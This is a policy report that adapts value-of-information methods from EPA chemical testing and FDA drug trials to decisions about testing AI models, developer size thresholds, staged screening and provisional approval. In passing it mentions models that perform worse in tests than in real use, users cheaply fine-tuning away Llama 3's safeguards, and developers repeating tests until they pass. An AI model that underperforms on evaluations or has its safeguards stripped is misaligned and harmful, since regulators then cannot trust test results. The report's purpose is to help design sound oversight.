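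In *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, Price, Hubbell and colleagues (2021) divide the cost of a test by the number of years in which it supports a correct decision, discounting both. This avoids putting a dollar value on health. For example, over a 20-year period, a $5m test that takes ten years and leads to the right decision 90 percent of the time costs about $0.85m per year of correct decisions. In their examples, making a test five times cheaper or five times faster could matter more than making it five times more precise. Precision mattered about as much as cost and speed when the regulator had to distinguish between small differences in risk. The method can rank tests but can't show whether any of them is worth doing.

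### The EPA's comparison of a five-day and a two-year study

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied the framework of Hagiwara and colleagues to two real procedures for estimating the daily dose of a chemical that people can take in without much risk. In the quick one, scientists give rats the chemical for five days and look for changes in gene activity in the rats' tissues. The traditional one uses a two-year study of rodents.

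*Parameterization of VOI Models Used in the Case Study* (Paoli, 2023) assumes that the quick procedure takes six months and costs $200,000, while the traditional one takes eight years and costs $4m. Four of those eight years go to a health assessment, which the study treats as free. It also assumes that the chemical reaches all 330 million Americans and that each resulting illness costs $10,000 a year.

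The EPA study assumes that the two-year rodent test is only modestly more precise than the five-day test. A cautious upper estimate of toxicity (the 95th percentile) is about 3.5 times the median estimate after the two-year test, compared with 5.3 times after the five-day test. Most of the uncertainty remaining after the two-year test comes from differences between rodents and people, which testing rodents for longer can't remove.

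Hagiwara, in *Case Study Results*, reports how delay changes the value of a five-day and a two-year study of a chemical with a medium level of exposure. For a cost-benefit regulator, immediate results would be worth $133bn from the five-day study and $143bn from the two-year study. After delay, the values are $121bn and −$26bn. For a fixed-target regulator, the values after delay are $284bn and $135bn, so the slower study is still worth doing if it is the only one available. The difference between the studies' costs, $200,000 and $4m, hardly matters compared with these amounts.

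The five-day study also did better in eight of the nine exposure scenarios for each kind of regulator, but the results depended on the value placed on an illness. When Hagiwara valued an illness at $1,000 a year, the two-year study became worthwhile for the cost-benefit regulator. At $110,000 a year, a value meant for deaths, both studies had negative values. If a chemical is likely to do that much harm, the regulator should restrict it rather than wait even six months for results.

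The EPA asked a panel of outside scientists to review the work. The EPA Board of Scientific Counselors' *Responses to Charge Questions* (2023) calls the study an "ambitious and appropriate" use of the method, but questions several of its assumptions:

- The eight-year duration needed more justification, and the panel wanted to see results for a six-year process.
- The study assumed that regulators start with no information about a chemical, when they nearly always have some.
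- It left out 90-day animal studies, which might have been a stronger rival to the five-day one.
- It took the cost of controls from air pollution rules, although it was about chemicals that people swallow.
- The estimate of the five-day study's error came from about a dozen chemicals, compared with about 600 for the two-year study.

The choice of control costs could make a large difference. According to Paoli, the study put the cost of eliminating exposure at $23.1bn a year, but the average European chemical restriction cost about $50m a year.

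The EPA Board of Scientific Counselors also pointed out that a study of gene activity doesn't show which disease a chemical causes, and that knowing the disease may have its own value. It warned against using the result to argue for dropping traditional testing elsewhere. The board thought it fairly obvious that society should prefer the five-day study if it gives about the same safe dose as the two-year one. The assumption that the two doses are similar is therefore the one to check most carefully.

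The final report, *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024), still concluded that a quicker assessment had significant public health and economic benefits. *Value of information case study strongly supports use of the Threshold* (Simon, Ryman and Becker, 2024) applied the EPA's framework to a method that needs no new animal test, because it sets a cautious safe dose using data on chemicals already tested. In all nine exposure scenarios, this method had a lower cost of delay and a higher return on investment than either animal study. Ryman and Becker work for the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, and Becker also sat on the review panel. Their employer's interest is a reason to check the assumptions, but they were right to include existing data as an option. An AI regulator should do the same, for example by asking whether results from a model's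 predecessor would be good enough.

### What changes when the product is an AI model

A chemical on the market usually stays in use during testing, so delay prolongs people's exposure to it. A developer can hold back a new AI model during testing, and delay then keeps people from benefiting from it. The EPA's study is little help in estimating those benefits because it left out the benefits of useful chemicals, such as disinfectants.

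The benefit lost during a delay is the difference between what people would gain from the new model and what they gain from the best one already available. If the new model is only slightly better, they lose little by waiting a month. The regulator should also count only the time by which testing delays the release. If the developer needs three of the four weeks for other preparations, testing delays the release by one week, and the delay costs $2m instead of $8m. But the developer may have to test an unfinished version to overlap the work in this way, and the result may be less accurate for the version it releases.

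If the model is already in use, its situation is closer to that of a chemical. The regulator could also restrict the model's release, acting on present knowledge and revising the decision later, an option the EPA's framework leaves out.

The table compares these options in the running example, again with invented figures, in millions of dollars. It assumes that the model will be useful for one year and that its costs and harms build up evenly over that year. The test's value and direct cost are still $35.9m and $5m.

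| While the test runs, the model is | Cost of delay, four-week test | Net benefit, four-week test | Cost of delay, half-year test | Net benefit, half-year test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 8 | 23 | 52 | −21 |
| On restricted release | 3 | 28 | 18 | 13 |
| On wide release | 6 | 25 | 38 | −7 |

Restricted release does best because it is already the regulator's best choice without a test. Waiting four weeks only delays the benefit of the test's result by four weeks, which costs 4/52 of $35.9m, or about $3m. A half-year test is worth requiring only if the model is on restricted release in the meantime. Half a year matters more here than in the chemical studies because it is half of this model's useful life, rather than a small part of 20 years.

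The figures for wide release are too optimistic if the harm could come all at once or if the developer can't withdraw the model. For instance, once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't delete their copies after a bad test result.

The chemical studies also show that a test can't resolve every uncertainty that matters to the decision. For the cost-benefit regulator, Hagiwara and colleagues found that the immediate value of test A fell from $9,817m to $3,988m when part of the uncertainty was about people's exposure rather than the chemical's toxicity. Similarly, an AI capability test doesn't show how many people would try to misuse the model. The EPA Board of Scientific Counselors suggested that better information about exposure could often be more cost-effective than more toxicity testing. For AI, that might mean collecting data on attempted misuse before paying for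 another capability test.

The chemical studies also favour cheap tests because regulators have so many chemicals to test, a reason that applies less to AI. In a case with less initial uncertainty, Hagiwara and colleagues found that test B had a net benefit of $1,416m for the fixed-target regulator, compared with $168m for test A. But test A cost a thousandth as much, so its return per dollar was far higher. Return per dollar is the better guide for an agency with a fixed budget and more than 86,000 chemicals on its inventory, because the money it saves can pay for tests on other chemicals. The EU Code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers. With so few models to test, a regulator should usually choose the test with the higher net benefit, even if it costs much more. If expert teams are scarce, the regulator should instead compare each test's net benefit per week of a team's time.

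## Deciding how much to ask of small and large developers

The broad test in the running example costs $5m, whoever built the model. That is 1 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500m in sales, but 25 percent for one with $20m. A small firm may also have to pay more for the same work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that large firms can afford their own compliance teams, while small ones must hire consultants or build the skills from scratch.

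To decide what to ask of small developers, the regulator needs to consider both this unequal burden and how much a test would improve the decision about releasing a small developer's model.

### What compliance costs small and large firms

Estimates of the cost of complying with AI regulation are rough. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one that puts the cost of complying with the EU AI Act at up to €400,000 for some types of system, and another of up to 17 percent of a system's total expense. The second dates from 2021, three years before the Act became law, and neither shows how the cost varies with firm size.

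The evidence is better for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider and compared EU firms with similar US firms in the same industries. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data than the US firms. Demirer and colleagues estimate from the firms' choices that the law raised the cost of data by about 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and 14 percent for the largest fifth.

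Most firms spend little on data, so their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. These estimates cover only costs that grow with the amount of data a firm holds, not fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer. Fixed costs are more like the cost of an AI test and probably burden small firms even more.

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied profits at 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries. Profits fell by 2.1 percent at the technology firms most exposed to EU consumers, though the effect had faded by 2019. Frey and Presidente conclude in their abstract that smaller companies bore the main burden, but their evidence is mixed. Firms with few employees lost about 2 percentage points more than firms with many, while firms with low sales did no worse than firms with high sales. They advise caution because large firms dominate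 their data. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, also found that small and medium-sized firms that rely on data fared worst, but their figures end in the GDPR's first year.

Across US regulation as a whole, mid-sized firms carry a heavier burden relative to their wage bill than the smallest or largest firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average for 2002 to 2014 was between 1.3 and 3.3 percent, depending on which tasks they counted. The share peaked in firms with about 500 employees, at 47 percent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than in the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute this pattern to exemptions for small firms and to large firms' ability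 to handle compliance centrally. They found no evidence that differences in enforcement explained it.

Their measure leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which may stop some firms from starting. Particular rules can also be much harder on small firms than the average suggests. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 1990 study that found large negative effects of US medicines regulation on small drug companies.

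If a testing law exempts small developers, it may weigh most on those that have just outgrown the exemption.

### Two small developers in the running example

Suppose two small developers each have a model that would bring a hundredth of the original model's benefit. Restricting either model would lose $0.6m instead of $60m, and waiting four weeks for a test would cost $0.08m instead of $8m. The test still costs $5m, and its accuracy and the 5 percent prior are unchanged.

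The first developer's model could also do only a hundredth of the harm, or $20m, perhaps because the danger comes from many people relying on its bad advice. The second developer's model could still do $2,000m of harm, because a single attacker with access could cause it. As before, all the figures are assumptions, and the amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | Original developer | Small developer, small harm | Small developer, full harm |
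|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from wide release if the model is dangerous | 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Loss from restricted release | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Break-even probability of danger | 3% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Value of perfect information | 57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Value of the broad test | 35.9 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Net benefit of the test | 22.9 | −4.7 | −5.1 |

For the first small developer, harm and benefit are smaller by the same factor, but the price of the test is unchanged. The test would change the decision as often as before, but each change is worth far less. The regulator should therefore not require the test at $5m, but should if it cost less than about $0.28m. When harm and benefit shrink together, the $5m test is worthwhile only for developers at least 18 percent as large as the original.

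For the second small developer, the test is worth nothing because the regulator should restrict the model whatever the result. After a clean result, the chance of danger is still 0.65 percent, more than 20 times the break-even probability. The test would have to catch more than 99.5 percent of dangerous models for a clean result to justify wide release.

More generally, no test can be worth more than the cost of restricting the model, because the regulator can always restrict it without testing. For both small developers, that limit is $0.6m, however great the possible harm.

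Neither developer should have to buy the test, but exempting the second from every duty would be far worse than exempting the first. Compared with restricting release, releasing the model widely without testing would raise the expected loss by $0.4m for the first developer and $99.4m for the second. The case for giving smaller developers a lighter duty therefore depends on whether their models would also do less harm.

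When the harm doesn't shrink, it makes sense to require safeguards before tests. The second developer would have to vet its customers and block dangerous uses from the start, and could pay for a better test later if it wanted to lift those restrictions. The regulator should also check that the restrictions work, since each 0.1 percentage point of probability that they fail completely adds $0.1m to the expected loss.

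A small developer's model may also be less capable, which would lower the probability of danger. But if the possible harm is $2,000m, the regulator should allow wide release without a test only if that probability is below 0.03 percent.

### Choosing which developers the rule covers

Lawmakers can't directly measure how much harm a model could do, so they set thresholds on things that are easier to measure. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, based on criteria such as their number of users and measured capabilities.

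California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It includes computing used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers that also, together with their affiliates, had more than $500m in revenue in the previous calendar year.

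New York originally defined a large developer by its spending on computing, with thresholds of $5m for a single model and $100m in total. Cooley reports that the amended law uses California's revenue threshold instead. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish a transparency report, but the law doesn't cover firms that only host, use or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

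Each criterion makes its own mistakes:

| Criterion | What it indicates | Dangerous cases it can miss | Harmless cases it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How capable the model is likely to be | Small models that learned from large ones | Large models with few dangerous abilities |
| Revenue | How much the developer can pay | Well-funded start-ups with few sales | Weak models from rich firms |
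| Number of users | How much benefit and everyday harm is possible | Little-used models that help one attacker | Popular models with weak abilities |
| Measured capability | How dangerous the model could be | Models that do worse in tests than in use | Models that know a lot but give attackers little practical help |
| Open release of weights | Whether the developer can still restrict the model | Dangerous models available only online | Weak models released for research |

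One advantage of using training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also spare most small firms, since a training run of that size costs about $100m, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). But a developer could start with a model below the threshold and improve it by fine-tuning. The paper therefore proposes counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15 percent of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that much fine-tuning would cost over $15m, so the rule would still spare individuals and small research groups.

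Developers can also get round a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. New York's original law covered distilled models with abilities similar to the large model's if the computing cost more than $5m. California's law has no explicit provision for them, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

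Revenue is a good guide to what a firm can afford, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the firm's models are. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that New York's legislators first chose a threshold based on computing costs because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. Under a revenue threshold, the second small developer in the example would escape the heaviest duties even though its model could do as much harm as the original.

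The number of users is unknown before release, when the regulator most needs to decide, so it is more useful for deciding whether to retest a model that has become popular. Measured capability comes closest to the danger itself, but someone has to run a test to find out which developers must test, which is practical only if that first test is cheap.

Open release of weights matters because it is irreversible and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, note that Meta tested whether Llama 3 would agree to produce harmful content, but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards by fine-tuning. The weights of closed models can also leak, and Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, suggest that evaluators should sometimes test a closed model as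 if its weights were public.

A regulator can use different criteria for different decisions. It could use compute, capability and open release to decide which models need safeguards or tests, and revenue to decide how much of the cost each developer pays. A dangerous model would then need safeguards even if its developer had little revenue.

Article 62 of the EU AI Act gives smaller firms training, advice and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where developers try out AI systems under an authority's supervision, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, add that the core services of these sandboxes must be free for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms.

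The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, extends several of the Act's allowances to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the medium-sized category. It also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which previously only the very smallest could do. The Commission had proposed limits for small mid-caps of 750 employees and either €150m in turnover or €129m in assets. The aim was to avoid a sudden jump in duties as a company grows, according to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* (2026).

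These allowances mostly help firms that build AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring. None of them removes the Article 55 duty to evaluate a model with systemic risk, so a start-up that trained such a model would have to evaluate it just as Google does.

### Sharing the cost of tests

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, has dealt with a similar problem since 2007. A company must register any substance it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. It must supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people a substance could reach, so the law generally requires less data when less harm is possible. The closest equivalent for AI is the number of users, which would work for the first small developer but not the second.

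REACH also makes companies that register the same substance submit most of their data together. They must share the results of animal tests and divide the cost fairly, and each company pays only for the data its own registration requires.

AI developers that build on the same underlying model could share tests in the same way. If one $5m test gave the regulator as much information about each of their models as a separate test would, it would be worthwhile for a group of 18 developers like the first small one, at about $0.28m each. But fine-tuning can change a model, whereas two companies' supplies of a chemical are much the same. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that developers who adapt someone else's model may disable its safety features by accident, so each of the 18 would still need a short check of its own safeguards.

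REACH registration fees are separate from the cost of testing and vary with tonnage and firm size. In October 2025 the Commission raised the standard fee by 19.5 percent for companies without verified small or medium-sized status, according to Ricardo's *REACH registration fee increases* (2025). From February 2027, companies will have to prove their size before they register instead of afterwards, according to Mondaq's *European Commission changes to SME verification coming in 2027*. A regulator that gives small AI developers a discount will need a similar check, particularly for start-ups that belong to larger groups.

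A statutory instrument, *2025 No. 299* (2025), made fees under the UK's own version of REACH depend on firm size alone, with one standard fee for all tonnages and lower fees for small and medium-sized firms. The standard fee for registering 1 to 10 tonnes rose by 46 to 95 percent, while fees for larger quantities fell.

Fees are also an unreliable source of income for a regulator. The European Commission's *Commission strengthens European Chemicals Agency* (2025) describes the agency's fee income as reduced and unpredictable since the last registration deadline in 2018. An AI regulator that depended on a fee for each new model could have similar trouble if developers released fewer models.

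Scaling fees to a developer's size changes who pays for a test without making the test cheaper. If the state paid $4.9m towards testing the first small developer's model, society would still be spending $5m on information worth $0.36m. To cut the cost, Paskov and colleagues recommend software that lets one organisation easily run another's tests, such as Inspect, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute. They expect such portable tests to save resources and reduce the pressure towards concentration that regulatory costs create. But a test that was free to obtain would still be too expensive for the first small developer if running it took $2m of expert time.

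Somebody has to build the shared tests. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements:

- A government body can build tests itself, which keeps them independent and lets the builders use classified information, but takes a lot of public money.
- It can build them jointly with contractors, who bring specialised skills but need coordination.
- Grants to outside groups encourage experiments and allow several teams to check one another's work, but give the government less control over quality.
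- AI companies have the most expertise and can work cheaply, but they have an interest in tests that make their models look good.

Government can also run the tests. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain, firms' claims were expensive to verify and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should be directly involved in the most safety-critical AI evaluations, and pay for them with a mix of public money and industry fees. They did not measure how well each regime worked, so their study is better evidence of what governments usually do than of what they should do. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, by their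 estimate, and recruiting that many qualified people could be harder than paying them.

### Whether testing rules protect large firms

The argument that testing rules entrench large firms starts from fixed costs. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a firm facing high compliance costs might never enter the market, leave it, or ignore the rules. Large firms can adapt more easily. Frey and Presidente report that Facebook responded to the GDPR by recruiting about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers. They also cite studies that found greater concentration among web technology suppliers after the law took effect. Other studies, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found less investment in technology ventures and fewer new apps.

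*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the GDPR studies that uniform duties burden small firms more than large ones, and recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest firms. Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt firms based on size where they can. Exempting smaller AI developers makes sense only if their models can do less harm than those of larger developers.

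But the most capable models are already too expensive for most firms to develop. A $5m test adds only 5 percent to the cost of a $100m training run, so it would deter few developers who can afford the training. In early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The GDPR, by contrast, affects more than 20 million firms. A public test might even help new developers by giving customers a reason to trust them. Buscemi and colleagues list credibility among the benefits that start-ups look for in a sandbox.

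The worry about entrenchment is therefore stronger for rules that cover firms adapting other companies' models than for rules limited to developers with $100m training runs. It could grow for those developers too, because a fixed compute threshold will cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Firms just above any threshold need particular attention, and duties that increase gradually would give firms less reason to stay below it.

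A regulator can also include competition in the calculation. Suppose restricting the second small developer's model would drive the firm out of business, and weaker competition would then cost consumers another $20m. The loss from restriction becomes $20.6m, and the value of the broad test rises from zero to $5.8m, just enough to cover its $5m price and the small cost of delay. But most of the gain would go to other companies' customers, so the developer would have little reason to buy the test itself, and the public should pay for it.

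## Putting tests in stages, as drug regulators do

A $5m test was too expensive for a small developer whose model could do little harm. Regulators can get more value from such a test by requiring it only for models that a cheaper test has flagged. Drug developers similarly begin with small trials and pay for large ones only if the early results are good enough.

### What happens in each phase of a drug trial

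In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tries a new drug on people. The application includes animal data and a plan for the trials. The agency has 30 days to review it and can order a "clinical hold" that delays or stops the trial if participants would face an unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research.

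The trials have three main phases. The numbers in the table are averages for 2000 to 2018 from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024).

| Stage | What researchers want to learn | People per trial | Cost of the stage | Drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose people can tolerate, and the immediate side effects | 51 | $7.1m | 60.2% |
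| Phase 2 | More about side effects, and early signs of benefit | 235 | $21.0m | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | Whether the drug helps the intended patients, and its rarer side effects | 630 | $89.3m | 65.5% |
| FDA review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | – | $2.6m | 88.3% |

After phase 1, the company decides whether to continue and at what dose. Phase 2 trials are too small to show that a drug works, but they help the company decide whether phase 3 is worth paying for and how to design it. After phase 3, the company decides whether to apply for approval. If the FDA approves the drug, phase 4 trials can follow several thousand patients who take it.

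Starting small limits the number of people a bad drug can hurt, but small trials reveal only common side effects. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, a trial in which 51 people take it has a 95 percent chance of missing the problem. With 3,000 people, the chance is 5 percent.

A drug that enters phase 1 has a 12.5 percent chance of approval, found by multiplying the four pass rates. Recent rates are lower. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts them at 47, 28, 55 and 92 percent for 2014 to 2023, which gives a 6.7 percent chance of approval.

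At the costs and pass rates in the table, taking 100 drugs through the three phases costs about $3.9bn, because only 60 reach phase 2 and 22 reach phase 3. Putting all 100 straight into phase 3 would cost $8.9bn. If the drugs that drop out early would have failed anyway, about 14 would pass phase 3 either way, so the early trials raise its pass rate from 14 to 66 percent. Researchers also learn from the early trials what dose to use. Without that knowledge, a phase 3 trial could easily fail even for a good drug.

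An early stage is useful only if its results predict those of later stages. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) report in *Need for NAMs* that 80 to 91 percent of drugs entering trials since the 1960s have failed, and that 77 percent of failures had biological causes, such as poor safety or efficacy. They take this as evidence of the limits of animal testing, the stage before phase 1. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing. The failure rate alone can't settle how well animal tests predict results in people, because companies seldom give people drugs that failed in animals, so nobody knows how many of those rejections were right.

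### Adding a screening test to the running example

Suppose the regulator adds a screening test that costs $0.2m and has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.6. Only the models it flags take the broad test (the "full test"), which costs $13m including the cost of delay. All these figures are assumptions, as is the independence of the two tests' errors.

Among 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, the screening test flags 49 dangerous models and 380 safe ones. The regulator releases the other 571, one of which is dangerous. The 429 flagged models then go through the full test, which flags about 44 of the dangerous ones and 76 of the safe ones. The regulator restricts these 120 and releases the remaining 309, about 5 of which are dangerous.

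The table gives the expected cost per model in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Cost of restrictions | Harm from dangerous releases | Cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, restrict every model | 60.0 | 0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| Full test for every model | 14.1 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 37.1 |
| Screening test alone | 25.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 27.9 |
| Screening, then full test if flagged | 7.2 | 11.8 | 5.8 | 24.8 |

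If a model clears the screening test, its chance of being dangerous falls to about 0.2 percent, which is so low that even a flag from the full test wouldn't justify restricting it. The 571 cleared models can therefore skip the full test and its four-week wait.

Adding the full test saves another $3.2m per model, but only by releasing more models, including about six dangerous ones in every thousand instead of one. If a dangerous release cost more than about $2,640m, instead of the assumed $2,000m, the regulator would do better to restrict every model the screening test flagged.

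Combining the two tests helps more when danger is less likely. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 1 percent. Without a test, the regulator would release the model at an expected loss of $20m. The screening test is worth nothing by itself, because a flag raises the chance of danger only to 2.4 percent, still below the break-even point of 3 percent. The full test is worth $5.6m, less than its $13m cost. Using the two tests in sequence, however, brings the total cost down to $13.1m.

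A flag from the screening test leaves the regulator close to the break-even point, where further information is worth most. The full test is worth $30.5m for a flagged model, over five times its value for an unscreened one. A regulator who assessed each test separately would reject both.

These results depend heavily on the tests making different mistakes. With a 5 percent prior, if the tests' mistakes overlapped as much as their error rates allow, the two-stage policy would cost $29.9m, more than screening alone. Two sets of virology questions would probably flag many of the same knowledgeable but harmless models. An uplift trial would be a better second stage, because it could show that a knowledgeable model gives novices little practical help.

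### How strong the evidence should be

Each stage also needs a pass mark. By convention, a drug trial allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work and about a 20 percent chance of rejecting one that does. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, choose the pass mark that minimises the expected harm to patients instead. The working-paper version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives the calculation for a drug with an even chance of working:

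Expected harm = ½(Nc₁α + nc₁) + ½(Nc₂β + γnNc₂)

Here N is the number of patients with the disease and n is the number in each of the trial's two groups. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting a useful one is β. c₁ is the harm per patient from the drug's side effects and c₂ is the harm per patient from the disease, on a scale where 1 is death.

The first bracket counts the harm from a useless drug, both to patients if the regulator wrongly approves it and to the people who take it in the trial. The second counts the harm to patients when a useful drug is wrongly rejected, or delayed by a larger trial. The term γ measures the harm from that delay, set at 0.004 percent of the disease's total harm for each patient added to a group.

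Montazerhodjat and Lo put the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every drug, using US data on the burden of disease. They put the harm from pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and from prostate cancer at 0.05, partly because prostate cancer already has good treatments. Isakov and colleagues find that regulators should accept a 23.9 to 27.8 percent chance of approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer, and a 1.2 to 1.5 percent chance for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5 percent limit is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. In the working paper, the best pancreatic cancer trial is also less than half the size of the best prostate cancer trial, because delay harms pancreatic cancer patients more.

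The calculation leaves out the money spent on useless drugs, and counting it would justify a stricter standard. The benchmark is also the pass mark for a single trial, although the FDA traditionally expected two. A useless drug has about a 0.06 percent chance of passing two independent trials, so the two-trial standard was stricter than the optimum even for prostate cancer.

The FDA didn't always insist on two pivotal trials. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the US market in 2020 had only one, BioPharma Dive reports. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders made one trial plus supporting evidence the default (Prasad and Makary, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). That evidence could come from animal studies, related drugs or patients' records.

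An AI regulator can use the same reasoning to check a standard that someone else proposes. Someone who would allow wide release only if the chance of danger is below 0.1 percent is treating a dangerous release as 1,000 times as bad as a restriction. If they think the ratio is closer to 33, as in the running example, they should accept a limit of 3 percent.

### When to stop a test

Researchers can also divide a single trial into stages. At planned points they examine the results so far, and stop if the drug is clearly working, clearly harmful or very unlikely to succeed. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that these designs reduce the average number of participants, so fewer people receive the worse treatment.

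Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers apply the usual 5 percent significance test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, they have about a 14 percent chance of finding an effect when none exists. Before a trial begins, its designers set stricter thresholds for the early checks to avoid this. FDA draft guidance from January 2026 describes another approach, in which researchers use Bayesian calculations to decide when to check the results and how to change the trial.

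Some AI tests can stop early without losing accuracy. For example, a model passes the test of 299 harmful requests only if it gives no harmful answers, so testers can stop at the first one. For a model that gives harmful answers to 1 percent of such requests, this cuts the average test to about 95 requests. Testers may still want to finish if the full count would help the developer repair the model. The regulator should fix the stopping rule beforehand, since models will pass too often if developers can repeat a test until they get a run with no harmful answers.

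### Approving first and confirming later

Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, the FDA can approve drugs for serious conditions on early evidence, provided the company confirms the benefit later. The early evidence is usually a surrogate measure, such as whether tumours shrink, that the agency considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effects of this early access for patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. The study covered 90 approved uses of cancer drugs from 2012 to 2020 and about 179,000 patients. Early access added about 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1bn, or roughly $263,000 per year of life added.

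More than two-thirds of the gain came from three approvals. Only 45 percent of the patients received a drug for a use in which it was shown to extend survival, and 17 percent received one for a use that later lost its approval. A stricter entry standard might have kept most of the benefit, but only if regulators could have identified those three approvals from the early evidence.

The confirming trials have often been slow. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, tracked 161 US cancer approvals that relied on trials without a control group. By August 2025, 71 had become regular approvals, 23 had been withdrawn after an average of five years, and 67 were still waiting for confirmation, 18 of them past their deadline.

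Favorable results also tend to arrive sooner. Confirmatory trials that showed a high benefit took a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. Companies may hurry when they expect to succeed, and a large benefit takes less time to detect. Either way, a regulator should become more doubtful about an approval the longer confirmation takes.

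Even a completed confirmatory trial may not show whether a drug benefits patients. Naci and colleagues cite research showing that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on surrogate measures, such as tumour shrinkage, in both the original trial and the confirmatory one. If shrinking tumours doesn't lengthen lives in a particular cancer, both trials will be misleading in the same way. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes criticism that withdrawals are slow even after a trial fails to confirm a benefit.

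Agencies that decide which treatments a health service will pay for face a similar choice. They can pay for a promising treatment for all patients while research continues ("approve with research") or only for patients in a study ("only in research"). Paying for everyone helps patients sooner if the treatment works, but it can make the research impossible, because few patients will risk getting a placebo in a trial when their doctor can prescribe the treatment. The agency should pay only for patients in a study if the information it would otherwise lose is worth more to future patients than early access is to present ones, or if it could not recover large costs after reversing its decision.

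Releasing an AI model usually doesn't prevent further testing, which is a reason to favour approval with research. But the result has to come quickly. If the model in the running example is on restricted release during the test and useful for a year, as before, a $5m test must produce its result within about ten months to be worth requiring. Failed cancer drug approvals take so long to be withdrawn, on average, that the model would be obsolete well before then.

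Provisional permission for an AI model should therefore lapse on a fixed date unless the developer has delivered the test result. Otherwise, a developer that expects a bad result has an incentive to delay.

### Proposals to approve AI models before release

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) proposes that developers should need a regulator's approval to train and release the most capable AI models. He traces the FDA's power over new drugs to a case in 1937, when an American company sold a liquid medicine, mainly for children with strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

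A 1938 law required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject one. Amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness.

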